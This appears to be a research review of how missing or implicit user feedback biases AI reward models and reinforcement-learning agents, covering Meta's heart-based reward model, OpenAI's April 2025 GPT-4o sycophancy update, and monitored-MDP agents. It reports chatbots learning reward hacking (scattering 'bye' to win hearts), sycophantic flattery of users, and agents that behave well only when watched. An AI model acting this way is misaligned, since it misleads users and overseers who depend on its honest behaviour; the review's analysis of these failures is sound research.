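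These accounts suggest that unhappy users don't always rate replies, although they are commonly assumed to be the ones who do. Someone who gives up on a hopeless conversation may leave no rating, just like someone who got the right answer and closed the window. However, the interviews were mostly about written corrections, and a sample of 16 people is too small to establish how common each reason is.

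The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, an interface that lets users comment on highlighted passages, compare versions of a reply, and open a side panel where the chatbot helps them work out what they want changed. Twenty people completed one writing task with it and another with ordinary ChatGPT. With FeedbackGPT, 58% of feedback messages referred to the user's goal, compared with 32% with ChatGPT, and 91% said what to change, compared with 66%. Messages were also more than twice as long. The wording was not significantly clearer, and participants rated their productivity about the same with both interfaces. Nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them.

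Participants had to work on each task for at least 20 minutes, and the researchers chose tasks that could not succeed without feedback. The study therefore supports FeedbackGPT as a way to get better feedback from people who already give some, but it did not test whether silent users would start giving feedback.

### Meta's model of who sends a heart

Han and colleagues used hearts to train a reward model called P[Love]. They collected a million replies from Meta AI, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation, and labelled a reply 1 if the user had added a heart and 0 if not. A random million would have contained only about 1,000 hearts, so they added hearted replies until these made up 10% of the data.

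This upsampling changes the scale of the scores but should preserve their order. Raising the share of hearts from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111, so a reply with a true 0.1% chance of a heart would score about 10%.

Even after upsampling, the zeros include both annoyed users and pleased users who never send hearts. P[Love] therefore estimates the chance that a user both likes a reply and sends a heart. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often use them to end a chat warmly.

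Users tend not to react positively when a chatbot declines a request, even if it is right to decline. Because silence counted as a zero, P[Love] sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. The researchers tried to filter such cases out of the training data, but this barely helped, so they left the data largely unfiltered and relied on a separate reward model for safety.

A reward model can be trained on yes-or-no labels from unrelated conversations instead of the usual comparisons between two replies to the same prompt. In a test on a public dataset, such a model was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply. But every reply in that test had a real label, so the result does not show that a missing reaction can be treated as a negative one.

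### Predicting hearts and measuring satisfaction

P[Love] predicted hearts well. Han and colleagues took ten successive versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly to win hearts, and averaged P[Love]'s scores for each version's replies to the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the heart rate when real users received each version. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval for such a correlation runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is high.

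Meta can therefore estimate before a release whether a new version will receive more hearts. The correlation does not show that P[Love] measures satisfaction, because it would be just as high if people sent hearts only for a cheerful tone. P[Love] was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues treat hearts as a practical proxy and write that they do not claim to optimise true user satisfaction directly.

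The main support for the proxy is that users who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Users whose share was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of returning, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. But this is a comparison between different users, and enthusiastic users may both send more hearts and return more often, whatever the quality of the replies.

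### What the chatbot learned from hearts

Han and colleagues next trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight P[Love] had alongside the reward models for helpfulness and safety. They assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
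| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Score from the helpfulness reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is well supported, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 37%. The interval for the 9.7% gain runs from 0.7% to 19% and is probably too narrow, because the researchers treated every prompt as independent. One person can send many prompts, and people differ in how readily they send hearts.

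The aggressive version also learned to say goodbye, with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". In some conversations it said "bye" at every turn, most often when the user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on P[Love] asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, presumably because people send hearts when a conversation ends. The chatbot had learned when users react as well as what they like. This kind of exploitation of a scoring rule is called reward hacking.

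But farewells explain only a little of the gain. The aggressive version used "bye" in about 20,800 more replies per million than the baseline. If "bye" raised each reply's chance of a heart by 0.1 percentage points, those replies would have produced about 21 of the 280 additional hearts. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, which the researchers noticed when they read the replies. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

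### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Raters can also mislead a developer by rating bad replies highly. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

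Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which compare versions on randomly chosen users, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

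OpenAI does not attribute the episode to missing ratings. It writes that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable replies, which could happen even if every user rated every reply. Two invented cases show the difference:

| | Flattering reply | Candid reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone rates** | | |
| Users who like it | 70% | 60% |
| Thumbs-up share of ratings | 70% | 60% |
| **Few people rate** | | |
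| Users who like it | 50% | 60% |
| Those who like it and rate | 4% | 1% |
| Those who dislike it and rate | 2% | 2% |
| Thumbs-up share of ratings | 67% | 43% |

The flattering reply is rated higher in both cases. In the case where everyone rates, the ratings accurately reflect what users like, so neither reminders nor weighting would change the result, and the developer needs another standard, such as whether the advice was sound. In the case where few people rate, most users prefer the candid reply, and more complete ratings would put it ahead.

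OpenAI's account does not include the response rates needed to tell these cases apart. OpenAI's A/B tests also tracked how people used the model and which of two replies they preferred. Usage is recorded whether or not people rate replies, so if it also favoured the update, non-response in the ratings cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI does not say which of these measures looked good.

Other evidence suggests that people who rate replies sometimes reward ones that are bad for them or for others. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations with Anthropic's Claude that a classifier had flagged as potentially disempowering the user had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the overall baseline. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts behind praised replies were slightly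 more toxic than average, and that users often praised a chatbot for answering a request it might have refused. Both findings cover only people who gave feedback, so they cannot show whether users who gave none have the same preferences.

OpenAI has since committed to testing for sycophancy before a release, and to blocking the release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. These changes address problems caused by what raters like. The company also planned an early testing phase for some releases, open to users who want to give feedback, but these volunteers may differ from the majority who rarely rate replies even more than ordinary raters do.

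### How ImplicitRM treats a missing reaction

Han and colleagues counted every reply without a heart as a zero. Wang and colleagues propose ImplicitRM, a method designed to avoid this when training reward models on signals such as copying. It builds on their formula Y = Y* × T, which treats a copy as the product of liking a reply and being disposed to act.

The two conditions divide replies into four groups, and only liked replies with an active user get copied. ImplicitRM trains two small neural networks on top of a language model. One estimates *p*, the chance that the user likes a reply, and the other estimates *t*, the chance that the user is disposed to act. For a reply that nobody copied,

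P(liked | not copied) = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt).

The numerator is the chance that the user liked the reply but was not inclined to act, and the denominator is the chance that they did not copy it, whatever the reason.

This probability becomes a partial label. Let *w* be 1 for a copied reply and the result of the formula for an uncopied one. The network that estimates *p* then learns by minimising the average of

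−[w log p + (1 − w) log(1 − p)].

An uncopied reply with w = 0.3 counts as 30% liked and 70% disliked. The network for *t* learns in the same way from the probability that the user was disposed to act. After each update, the method recalculates the partial labels from the new estimates.

Wang and colleagues prove that this objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities for the four groups are correct, meaning that on average it equals the loss a developer would compute if they knew every user's true preference. But estimating those probabilities correctly generally requires knowing *p*, which the developer is trying to learn.

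### Two explanations for the same copy rate

Copies alone cannot supply that knowledge. Suppose 5% of users copy a certain kind of reply. At least two explanations fit:

| | Few like it | Many like it |
|---|---|---|
| Users who like it (p) | 10% | 50% |
| Those who copy it if they like it (t) | 50% | 10% |
| Users who copy it | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that a user who did not copy it liked it | 5.3% | 47.4% |

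ImplicitRM's training does not distinguish between them. If it starts from *p* = 10% and *t* = 50%, the 5% of replies that users copied count as fully liked and the other 95% count as 5.3% liked. The average is 10%, so *p* does not change. If it starts from *p* = 50% and *t* = 10%, the average is 50%, and *p* again does not change. The same happens for any pair of values whose product is 5%. The objective is also symmetric in *p* and *t*, so swapping the two networks would fit the log equally well, and the developer could not tell from the copies which network had learned what people like.

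Information from outside the log can determine *t*. For example, if the developer asks a random sample of users and half of them like the reply, *t* must be 10%. Assumptions about the text might also help, such as that the tendency to copy depends only on the type of question, but the unbiasedness proof includes no such assumption.

### What the ImplicitRM experiments tested

The formula for partial labels multiplies *p* by *t*, which assumes that, for a given prompt and reply, a user's disposition to act is independent of whether they like the reply. Wang and colleagues state this assumption in their proof, but in their experiments the simulated user is disposed to act with probability 1 after a liked reply and 0.5 after a disliked one.

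The assumption would still hold trivially if the prompt and reply fully determined the label, since each reply in the datasets has only one label. In practice the networks can only estimate it, and among replies they can't distinguish, acting does depend on liking. This probably matters little for estimating preferences, because nobody copies a disliked reply, whether or not they were disposed to act. The formula remains correct if *t* means the chance of acting among users who like the reply.

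A more serious limitation is that the simulated users copied every reply they liked, and the researchers then hid copies at random until only a chosen share was visible. Every liked reply therefore had the same chance of appearing as copied, whether it answered a factual question or continued a casual conversation, but the method was meant for data in which those chances differ.

ImplicitRM still did best in these tests. The table shows R², the share of variation in the true labels that each reward model's predictions explained.

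| Dataset | Counting every blank as a dislike | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement came from not treating unrated replies as dislikes, a mistake the best competing methods also avoid. The benefit was largest when few liked replies were visible. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over the simplest method fell from about 0.65 to 0.10 as the share of liked replies that were visible rose from 10% to 90%.

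In another test, the researchers froze the network that estimates *t*, and R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.79 to 0.65. They took this as evidence that the tendency to act varies between replies. But in their simulation, every liked reply had the same chance of being visible, so R² may have fallen because the frozen network's estimates were wrong on average.

Wang and colleagues also used their PKU-SafeRLHF reward model to train chatbots. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, another AI model judged 93% of one chatbot's replies safe, compared with 84% when the reward model had counted blanks as dislikes. The "preference" in this test was an existing label for how harmful a reply was, so none of these experiments measured whether people copied a chatbot's reply.

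### Filling in the missing ratings

A developer can also predict what users who didn't answer would have said. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes how Microsoft did this for a chatbot that asked "Did this solve your problem?", a question most users ignored. Microsoft needed the answers to train the part of the chatbot that decides whether to offer a solution or ask what the user means. The team trained a model on users who had answered and used it to fill in the missing answers. The model's inputs included whether the chatbot had offered a solution directly and whether the user had clicked "None of the above". Training on the filled-in answers gave better results on held-out data than training on the recorded answers alone.

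The researchers did not know whether the answers were missing at random. If users who did not answer had solved their problems less often than users with the same clicks who answered, the predictions for them would be too high, and comparing predictions with recorded answers would not reveal the error. The researchers also chose not to use requests for a human agent as an input. These requests would have predicted the answer well, but the researchers considered them a consequence of a bad experience and so a doubtful input. Leaving them out discards useful evidence about users who did not answer, because someone who ignored the question and then asked for a human probably still had a problem.

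Nam and colleagues instead used a language model to look for approval or frustration in the developer's next message to Cider Chat. This gave a signal on about 8% of turns (about 7% negative and 1% positive), over 13 times as many as the thumbs ratings did. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and their labels matched the language model's 75% of the time.

This method also misses some developers' reactions. About a third of the conversations contained only one message from the developer, so there was no later message to classify. Those developers may have been satisfied or may have given up. In the remaining conversations, the language model classified most messages as neutral, and a developer who calmly asks the next question could have found the previous answer excellent or useless.

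Morandi and Viswanathan correct ratings using prior assumptions about how often people respond. Their approach needs less data but depends on where those assumptions come from. They recommend basing the assumed response rates on dashboard figures. If 5% of all replies get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down, an operator would assume that satisfied users rate 10% of the time and dissatisfied users are twice as likely to rate.

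Morandi and Viswanathan write that this requires no estimate of quality, but they derived the shortcut by assuming that about half of all replies are good. The shortcut therefore centres the estimate of satisfaction near 50% whatever users clicked. Multiplying the odds among the ratings, 5 to 10, by the assumed ratio of 2 gives odds of 1 to 1, or 50% satisfaction. If the dashboard showed 10% thumbs-up and 2% thumbs-down, the assumed ratio would be 0.2, and the answer would again be 50%. The published tests used fixed starting values instead, so they do not show how the shortcut performs. An operator could avoid the problem by measuring the response rates on a small sample of replies whose quality is known.

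Language models could also judge the unrated replies, but they may miss faults that users would have pointed out. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) inserted errors into good replies and asked a model to improve each reply, with and without a simulated user's comment on the error. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 96% of the errors with the comment and 86% without it. For the errors it fixed only with the comment, a stronger model compared the two revisions and preferred the corrected one just 55% of the time.

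With comments from real conversations, the stronger model preferred the fixed version only 34% of the time. That figure is less reliable because AI also judged which replies had been fixed, and those judgments agreed only weakly with human checks on the real conversations. They agreed much better on the inserted errors.

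## Learning agents whose supervisor is absent or declines to label

Some learning systems can influence which human judgments go missing, because they can ask a person for a judgment or act where a person will see them. Meta's chatbot, by contrast, had no control over which users sent it a heart. A badly designed system with this influence may learn to do its job only when someone is watching, or direct its questions to people who never answer.

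A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error. At each step it observes a state, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. From these it learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, aiming for the highest total reward over time. Most methods assume that the agent sees every reward. But a robot that waters houseplants might depend on its owner to tell it when it has done well, and the owner may be out all day.

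### Rewards that exist but go unseen

The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A monitored Markov decision process adds a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the agent sees each reward. The monitor has its own states, such as "owner at home", and its own actions, such as "ask the owner". It can also have its own rewards, which are usually negative because supervision costs something. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, define the agent's goal as maximising the expected value of

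sum over t of γ^(t−1) × (environment reward + monitor reward),

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The environment reward counts in full even when the monitor returns only a symbol for "unobserved". Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a supervisor who leaves. The task stays the same, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if they were there.

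Parisi and colleagues illustrate this with an agent in a corridor. A small coin lies one step to its left and a large coin at the far right end. The agent receives the value of any coin it collects, but it sees that value only if it has pressed a button that turns on monitoring. It receives a penalty for every step that monitoring is on. The best policy is to fetch the large coin without pressing the button, but the agent has to press the button and take the penalty first to discover that policy.

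Suppose the small coin is worth 1, the large coin is worth 10, and monitoring reduces the reward by 4 in total on the way to the large coin. Many learning algorithms explore optimistically, assuming that untried actions are valuable and lowering the estimate if the reward they observe is lower. An optimistic agent might assume that each coin is worth 20. It takes the small coin with monitoring off and does not see the reward, so it has no reason to lower its estimate. The large coin looks just as good but is further away, and pressing the button looks as if it would only lose the agent 4 in reward. The agent therefore takes the small coin every time.

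### Why a missing reward is not a zero

A simple way to fill the gaps is to record every unobserved reward as zero, but this gives the agent a different task:

| Behaviour | True total | Total with unobserved rewards as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Small coin, monitoring off | 1 | 0 |
| Large coin, monitoring off | 10 | 0 |
| Large coin, monitoring on | 6 | 6 |

An agent that maximises the last column will press the button for ever, although it would earn 4 more by leaving it alone.

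In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) found this in a simulation of the plant-watering robot. The robot moved around a 10-by-10 grid with eight plants. It earned 1 for watering a dry plant and lost 1 for watering a wet one or 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. At any step, it could ask for monitoring, which revealed that step's reward, but it lost 0.2 each time it asked. The researchers compared three ways of handling steps whose reward the robot had not seen, running each 10 times.

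When unseen rewards counted as zero, the robot learned to ask for monitoring at every step. Watering a dry plant scored 0.8 with monitoring and 0 without it, which partly explains this behavior but not why the robot also asked while it was only moving about. When the algorithm discarded the steps with unseen rewards, the robot learned to ask only when it was watering, since it never learned that watering unobserved was worth just as much. The third method trained a reward model on the rewards the robot had seen and used the model's predictions in place of the unseen ones. With this method, the robot watered the plants properly and soon stopped asking for monitoring.

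### Exploring without relying on rewards

A reward model needs observed rewards to learn from, and the optimistic agent in the corridor never collects any. Parisi and colleagues therefore separate exploration from the pursuit of reward. Their algorithm counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state, including the monitor's actions and states. It then finds the least-tried combination and computes

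β = log(steps so far) / (times the agent has tried that combination).

If β is above a threshold, the agent goes and tries that combination. Otherwise it takes the action it currently believes is best. With a threshold of 1, after 1,000 steps the agent returns to any combination it has tried fewer than 7 times, and after a million steps to any it has tried fewer than 14 times. The required number of tries grows so slowly that exploration takes up a shrinking share of the agent's time.

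The agent also has to learn how to reach each combination. It learns this from a separate signal, which is 1 when the agent arrives and 0 otherwise. The agent can see this signal whether or not anyone is supervising.

The researchers tested the algorithm in small grid worlds with a large coin worth 1 and "distracting" coins worth 0.1, combining each world with five monitors. One monitor hid half of the non-zero rewards at random. With the others, the agent had to ask, press a button, find whichever expert was available, or complete a sequence of penalized actions to see rewards. In 100 runs of each combination, the researchers' algorithm was the only one that found the best policy in the vast majority of runs for every combination. Optimism was the best method when the agent saw all rewards and its actions had predictable effects, but it failed when half of the non-zero rewards were randomly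 hidden.

The proof that the algorithm eventually finds the best policy requires that the agent can get from any situation to any other, that every reward is visible in some circumstances, and that the monitor is truthful, meaning it returns either the true reward or nothing. The last condition rules out cases where the owner substitutes another answer, such as tapping "good" to stop the robot asking. The theory also assumes that rewards stay fixed. In all of these tests the best policy never asks for monitoring, and an agent that has stopped asking would not notice if its owner's wishes changed.

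### Rewards that nobody will ever show

Kazemipour and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that every reward is visible at some point, since human supervisors may, for instance, never be available in the evening. If a reward is never visible, no amount of exploration will let an agent distinguish its own task from others in which that reward is higher or lower. They call such a task unsolvable and aim instead for the policy that would be best if every never-visible reward had the lowest possible value.

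An agent that assumes the worst too early will never check whether the reward was visible after all. Their algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In "optimize" episodes, the agent assumes the worst about any reward it has never seen. In "observe" episodes, it ignores rewards and tries to see the ones it has not yet seen. To decide where to look, it calculates how likely the reward could still be to appear after n failed attempts:

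highest plausible probability = 1 − exp(−c/n),

where c sets the level of confidence. With c = 3, a reward could still have a 26% chance of appearing after 10 failures, but only a 3% chance after 100. The agent gradually stops looking, and the number of observe episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total.

In one test, the agent had to reach a treasure worth 1 while avoiding a snake worth −10 and some squares whose reward it could never see. Even when the monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time it was on, the agent learned the cautious policy, though much more slowly. The theoretical limit on learning time is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward, so a 5% chance can make learning take 20 times as long. An agent that knew the monitor's rules in advance needed 30% fewer steps on average. The new algorithm did better than the old one on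 43 of the 48 benchmarks from the 2024 paper and about equally well on the other five.

The treasure test favoured caution because the hidden squares were worth −10, the worst value possible. If one of them had held a larger treasure, the cautious agent would have missed it. The older algorithm kept visiting the hidden squares because it started with random guesses about their value and never saw anything to correct them. Kazemipour and colleagues note that starting it with low guesses would eventually have solved this.

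An agent can also guess unseen rewards from similar situations. In another of Mohammedalamen and Bowling's tests, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of the room. That makes the task formally unsolvable, yet the robot watered plants about equally well in both halves, because its reward model had learned what a dry plant looks like. The researchers then put cacti in the unmonitored half, where watering one lost the robot 1 point, a penalty it never saw. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the other plants, even though they looked different.

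As a remedy, they trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The models should agree on situations that the training data covered well, but may differ on others. To train the most cautious policy, they repeatedly drew ten of these models and improved the policy's score under whichever gave the worst result. The unmonitored half of the test room contained several unfamiliar kinds of plant. A robot with a single reward model watered one of these kinds about four times per episode. The cautious robot watered it about a fifth as often, while watering ordinary plants slightly more.

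This does not show that caution would have saved the cacti in the earlier test. The later room also had cacti in its monitored half, so every model had already learned not to water them. The researchers measured only how often the robot watered the unfamiliar plants, and a plant that needed water would have been worse off with the cautious robot.

### Rewards that go missing because of their value

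All these agents estimate unseen rewards from the ones they have seen. Suppose an action earns 1 half the time and 0 half the time, and the monitor hides half of the 1s. The visible rewards average 1/3 instead of 1/2, however often the agent tries the action. One of Parisi and colleagues' monitors hid only non-zero rewards, but each coin always had the same value, so an agent could learn that value from seeing it once.

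Statisticians and computer scientists have studied this problem in multi-armed bandits, where an algorithm repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options and learns from the outcomes. Its regret is the total it loses by not always choosing the best option. Mahrooghi and colleagues show how regret depends on why outcomes are missing. If outcomes are missing completely at random, the algorithm can ignore the missing ones. It learns more slowly, and the limit on its regret grows by a factor of 1/√γ, where γ is the share of outcomes that arrive. Losing three quarters of the outcomes therefore doubles the limit. If outcomes are missing at random, meaning that a recorded variable affects which ones are missing, the algorithm has to adjust for that variable. In simulations with 10 options and 100,000 rounds, the regret of a standard algorithm without this adjustment grew almost in proportion to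 time.

If an outcome's own value affects whether it is missing, the algorithm needs another source of information. Mahrooghi and colleagues use a shadow variable, which is always recorded, is related to the outcome, and is unrelated to whether the outcome is missing once the outcome itself is taken into account. Chen and colleagues use a language model's guesses about silent customers in the same way. The algorithm learned successfully in the bandit simulation, but every outcome had at least a 50% chance of being observed, which is far higher than the feedback rate for most chatbots.

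### A worked example with a shadow variable

Suppose a clinic treats 1,000 patients and asks each whether they feel better. Patients who have not improved are less likely to answer. All 1,000 have a blood test the next day.

| | Improved | Not improved |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 |
| Answered | 300 | 100 |
| Did not answer | 200 | 400 |
| Normal blood test | 90% | 50% |

The clinic receives 400 answers, of which 75% report an improvement. It also has test results for the 600 patients who didn't answer, of which 380 are normal and 220 abnormal. If it assumes that these patients improved as often as those who answered and had the same test result, it estimates that 70% of all patients improved. That is still far above the true 50%, because even among patients with the same result, those who had not improved were less likely to answer.

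The shadow-variable method starts from the patients who answered. Among them, 90% of the improved and 50% of the others had a normal test. The clinic looks for a score x for a normal test and a score y for an abnormal one, such that the average score is 1 for improved patients and 0 for the others:

0.9x + 0.1y = 1

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.

The solution is x = 1.25 and y = −1.25. Adding these scores over the silent patients gives 1.25 × 380 − 1.25 × 220 = 200, which is the number of silent patients who improved. Adding the 300 who reported an improvement gives an estimate of 500 out of 1,000, or 50%.

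This works under four conditions:

- Among patients with the same true outcome, the test result must be unrelated to whether they answered.
- The test must be related to the outcome. If 70% of both groups tested normal, the two equations would contradict each other.
- The test must have enough distinct results. A five-point answer generally needs at least five distinguishable results, since each point on the scale adds an equation.
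- Patients with every possible outcome must have some chance of answering.

The first condition is the hardest to check because the clinic doesn't know the outcomes of silent patients. Suppose a nurse phones everyone who did not answer and adjusts their medication before the blood test, so that 70% of the silent patients who had not improved now test normal. The same calculation would then put improvement at 70%.

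### Judging a new policy from old records

Hospitals cannot try every treatment policy on patients, but off-policy evaluation can use records of patients treated under one policy to estimate how well another would do. It combines rewards over many steps, so if some rewards are missing, errors in estimating them can build up.

In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, Wei, Qu and Miao (2026) extend the scoring method in the worked example to sequences of decisions, using the patient's next recorded state as the shadow variable. Hospitals usually record that state anyway, so the method needs no extra measurement. The researchers learn the scoring rule, which they call a bridge function, from steps with a recorded reward and use it to fill in the missing rewards. The new policy may react to a missing outcome, for example by lowering the dose, but only after the next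 state has been recorded.

The researchers tested the method on records of 13,943 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The reward at each step was the fall in the patient's SOFA score, which measures organ failure. The records were complete, so the researchers hid some of the rewards, low ones more often. The table gives the estimated value of the new policy.

| Rewards hidden | Using all rewards | Bridge function | Dropping steps with hidden rewards | Predicting from visible rewards |
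|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.94 | 2.99 | 4.54 | 6.22 |
| 40% | 2.81 | 3.39 | 5.81 | 9.55 |
| 60% | 2.46 | 3.81 | 7.33 | 13.17 |
| 80% | 2.32 | 4.98 | 11.76 | 20.02 |

The value falls from row to row even with all rewards because this policy lowers doses after a hidden outcome, and does so more often when more outcomes are hidden. Predicting the hidden rewards from the visible ones was worse than dropping them because the predictions had the same bias, which then carried into later calculations.

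With 80% of rewards hidden, Wei and colleagues' estimate was more than twice the full-data estimate, although they describe their estimates as close to the full-data ones even when many rewards are missing. Its standard error was only 0.03, so a hospital could not have detected the discrepancy from the result alone. The test may also have been easy, because the recorded states include the SOFA score. If that score was updated at every step, subtracting each score from the next would have given the hidden rewards exactly. In their simulations, the bridge function usually had a large advantage, but two simpler methods did about as well when rewards were a simple linear function of the states and 80% were missing.

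When a patient leaves and the hospital records nothing more, there is no recorded next state to learn from. Wang and colleagues (2025) study off-policy evaluation with this kind of dropout. They prove that the recorded steps are enough if dropout depends on the recorded past, but that using them alone can bias the result if dropout depends on the missing outcome. The recorded data cannot show which case applies. Without an auxiliary variable, an analyst may be unable to recover the dropout probabilities even after assuming specific formulas for both them and the outcomes. ImplicitRM has a similar difficulty when it learns only from copies.

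Wang and colleagues use a shadow variable to estimate each patient's chance of staying, then weight the recorded steps by the inverse of that chance. In a simulation where higher rewards made people more likely to leave, the estimate from the recorded steps alone was about 0.6 too low. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 90% of the time with 500 simulated people, but only 82% of the time with 1,000, because the intervals had narrowed around the wrong number. The weighted estimates were off by less than 0.03, and their intervals contained the true value 93% to 98% of the time.

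The researchers also used sepsis records, in which about 72% of patients had incomplete data, mostly because they left intensive care early. They chose the patient's previous score on a scale of consciousness as the shadow variable. They assumed this score helps to predict how the patient will do, but that doctors base discharge on the current score. A doctor who also considers the previous score would break that assumption. Weighting changed the estimates very little. For the treatment patients actually received, it raised the estimate from 2.36 to 2.38.

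To test whether weighting could correct a known bias, the researchers took 4,490 complete records and removed steps using a rule they had written. The rule did not use the previous consciousness score, so the shadow-variable assumption held by design. The estimated value of the actual treatment was 1.08 from the full records, 0.50 from the remaining steps alone, and 0.99 from the weighted steps. The weighted estimate still had considerable uncertainty, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 2.

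### Asking about items that rarely get an answer

The methods so far work with whatever rewards or records arrive. Active learning applies earlier, when the system decides what to ask people about. The system can choose the items it is least sure of, or it can train several models and choose the items on which they disagree most, a strategy known as query-by-committee. It then adds the new labels, retrains and chooses again.

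Robinson and colleagues distinguish two ways in which non-response harms a system that learns by requesting labels. The system gets fewer labels, which they call the volume effect. If some kinds of item get fewer responses than others, it also learns from a distorted mix, which they call the imbalance effect. Both effects influence what the system asks next, and can trap it in a loop of requesting labels for items that never get one, which the researchers compare to black holes.

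Their correction multiplies how informative a label would be by the probability of getting it:

score = informativeness × estimated probability of a response.

Suppose a fraud detector rates emails with phishing links at 0.9 for informativeness and emails asking for payment details at 0.5. Reviewers label 1% of the first kind and 60% of the second. Multiplying informativeness by the labeling rate gives scores of 0.009 and 0.30, so the system asks about payment emails. Each new label makes the next one less informative. Once the informativeness of payment emails falls below 0.015, their score falls below 0.009 and the system asks about phishing links instead.

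The estimated response probability may be wrong, especially for items the system has rarely asked about. Robinson and colleagues therefore use the 95th percentile of the plausible values instead of the central estimate, a correction called the Upper Confidence Bound of the Expected Utility (UCB-EU). If the response rate for phishing links could plausibly be as high as 10%, their score rises to 0.09 and the system asks about them again sooner.

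A system can learn the response probability even where it has no labels, because it always observes whether a request was answered. In online advertising, for example, an advertiser learns whether someone buys a product only if they click on the advert, but it learns whether they click every time it shows one. Robinson and colleagues report that UCB-EU substantially improved predictions of this kind on data from an e-commerce platform.

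They also ran simulations on four artificial datasets. Each system began with two labelled examples and made 10 requests in each of 50 rounds. On average 30% of requests got an answer, but in one region of the data only 0.1% did. A system that made all 500 requests in that region would receive half a label on average. The systems still improved, though often more slowly, when the same number of non-responses were spread at random, but they stopped improving or got worse when non-response was concentrated in one region.

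With query-by-committee, UCB-EU substantially improved results on three of the four datasets. It helped less when the system selected the items with the least certain predictions, but that strategy did worse than random selection even without the correction.

On the fourth dataset, which has a U-shaped pattern, UCB-EU made the results worse, most clearly for systems that requested labels for the items they were least sure of. The examples people labelled were misleading about the region where people rarely answered. A system that directs its requests towards items people are likely to answer collects more of these examples, and may become more confident in the wrong pattern.

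The simulations also gave UCB-EU unusually good information, because the researchers had trained almost perfect models of response probability in advance. They did not examine non-response that depends on something the system has not recorded. If reviewers skip the emails they privately suspect are fraudulent, a correction based on the type of email will not reveal this. If UCB-EU were used to choose people instead of items, it would send more questions to those who usually answer, so the training data would represent the others even less.

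### What a designer can arrange

Whether an algorithm can ignore missing rewards depends largely on who or what caused them to be missing. If the owner of the plant-watering robot comments only when they feel like it, their silence may depend on how well the robot did. If the robot instead picks waterings at random and asks about those, it can ignore the ones it didn't ask about, just as a developer can ignore replies that a server fault left without a rating box. Only the owner's failure to answer a request might then depend on how well the robot did.

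The robot could ask more often about unfamiliar plants, as an active learner would, instead of choosing purely at random. It must record the probability with which it chose each watering and sometimes ask about every kind. The labels it didn't request are then missing at random, and the robot can correct for them with exact weights computed from the recorded probabilities.

A designer can also keep some tasks solvable by arranging occasional supervision. If the owner is never home in the evening, one evening visit a month would let the robot observe rewards it could otherwise only guess or assume to be bad. Kazemipour and colleagues' results suggest that even rare visits help, though learning may take much longer, and that the robot will learn faster if it is given the schedule.

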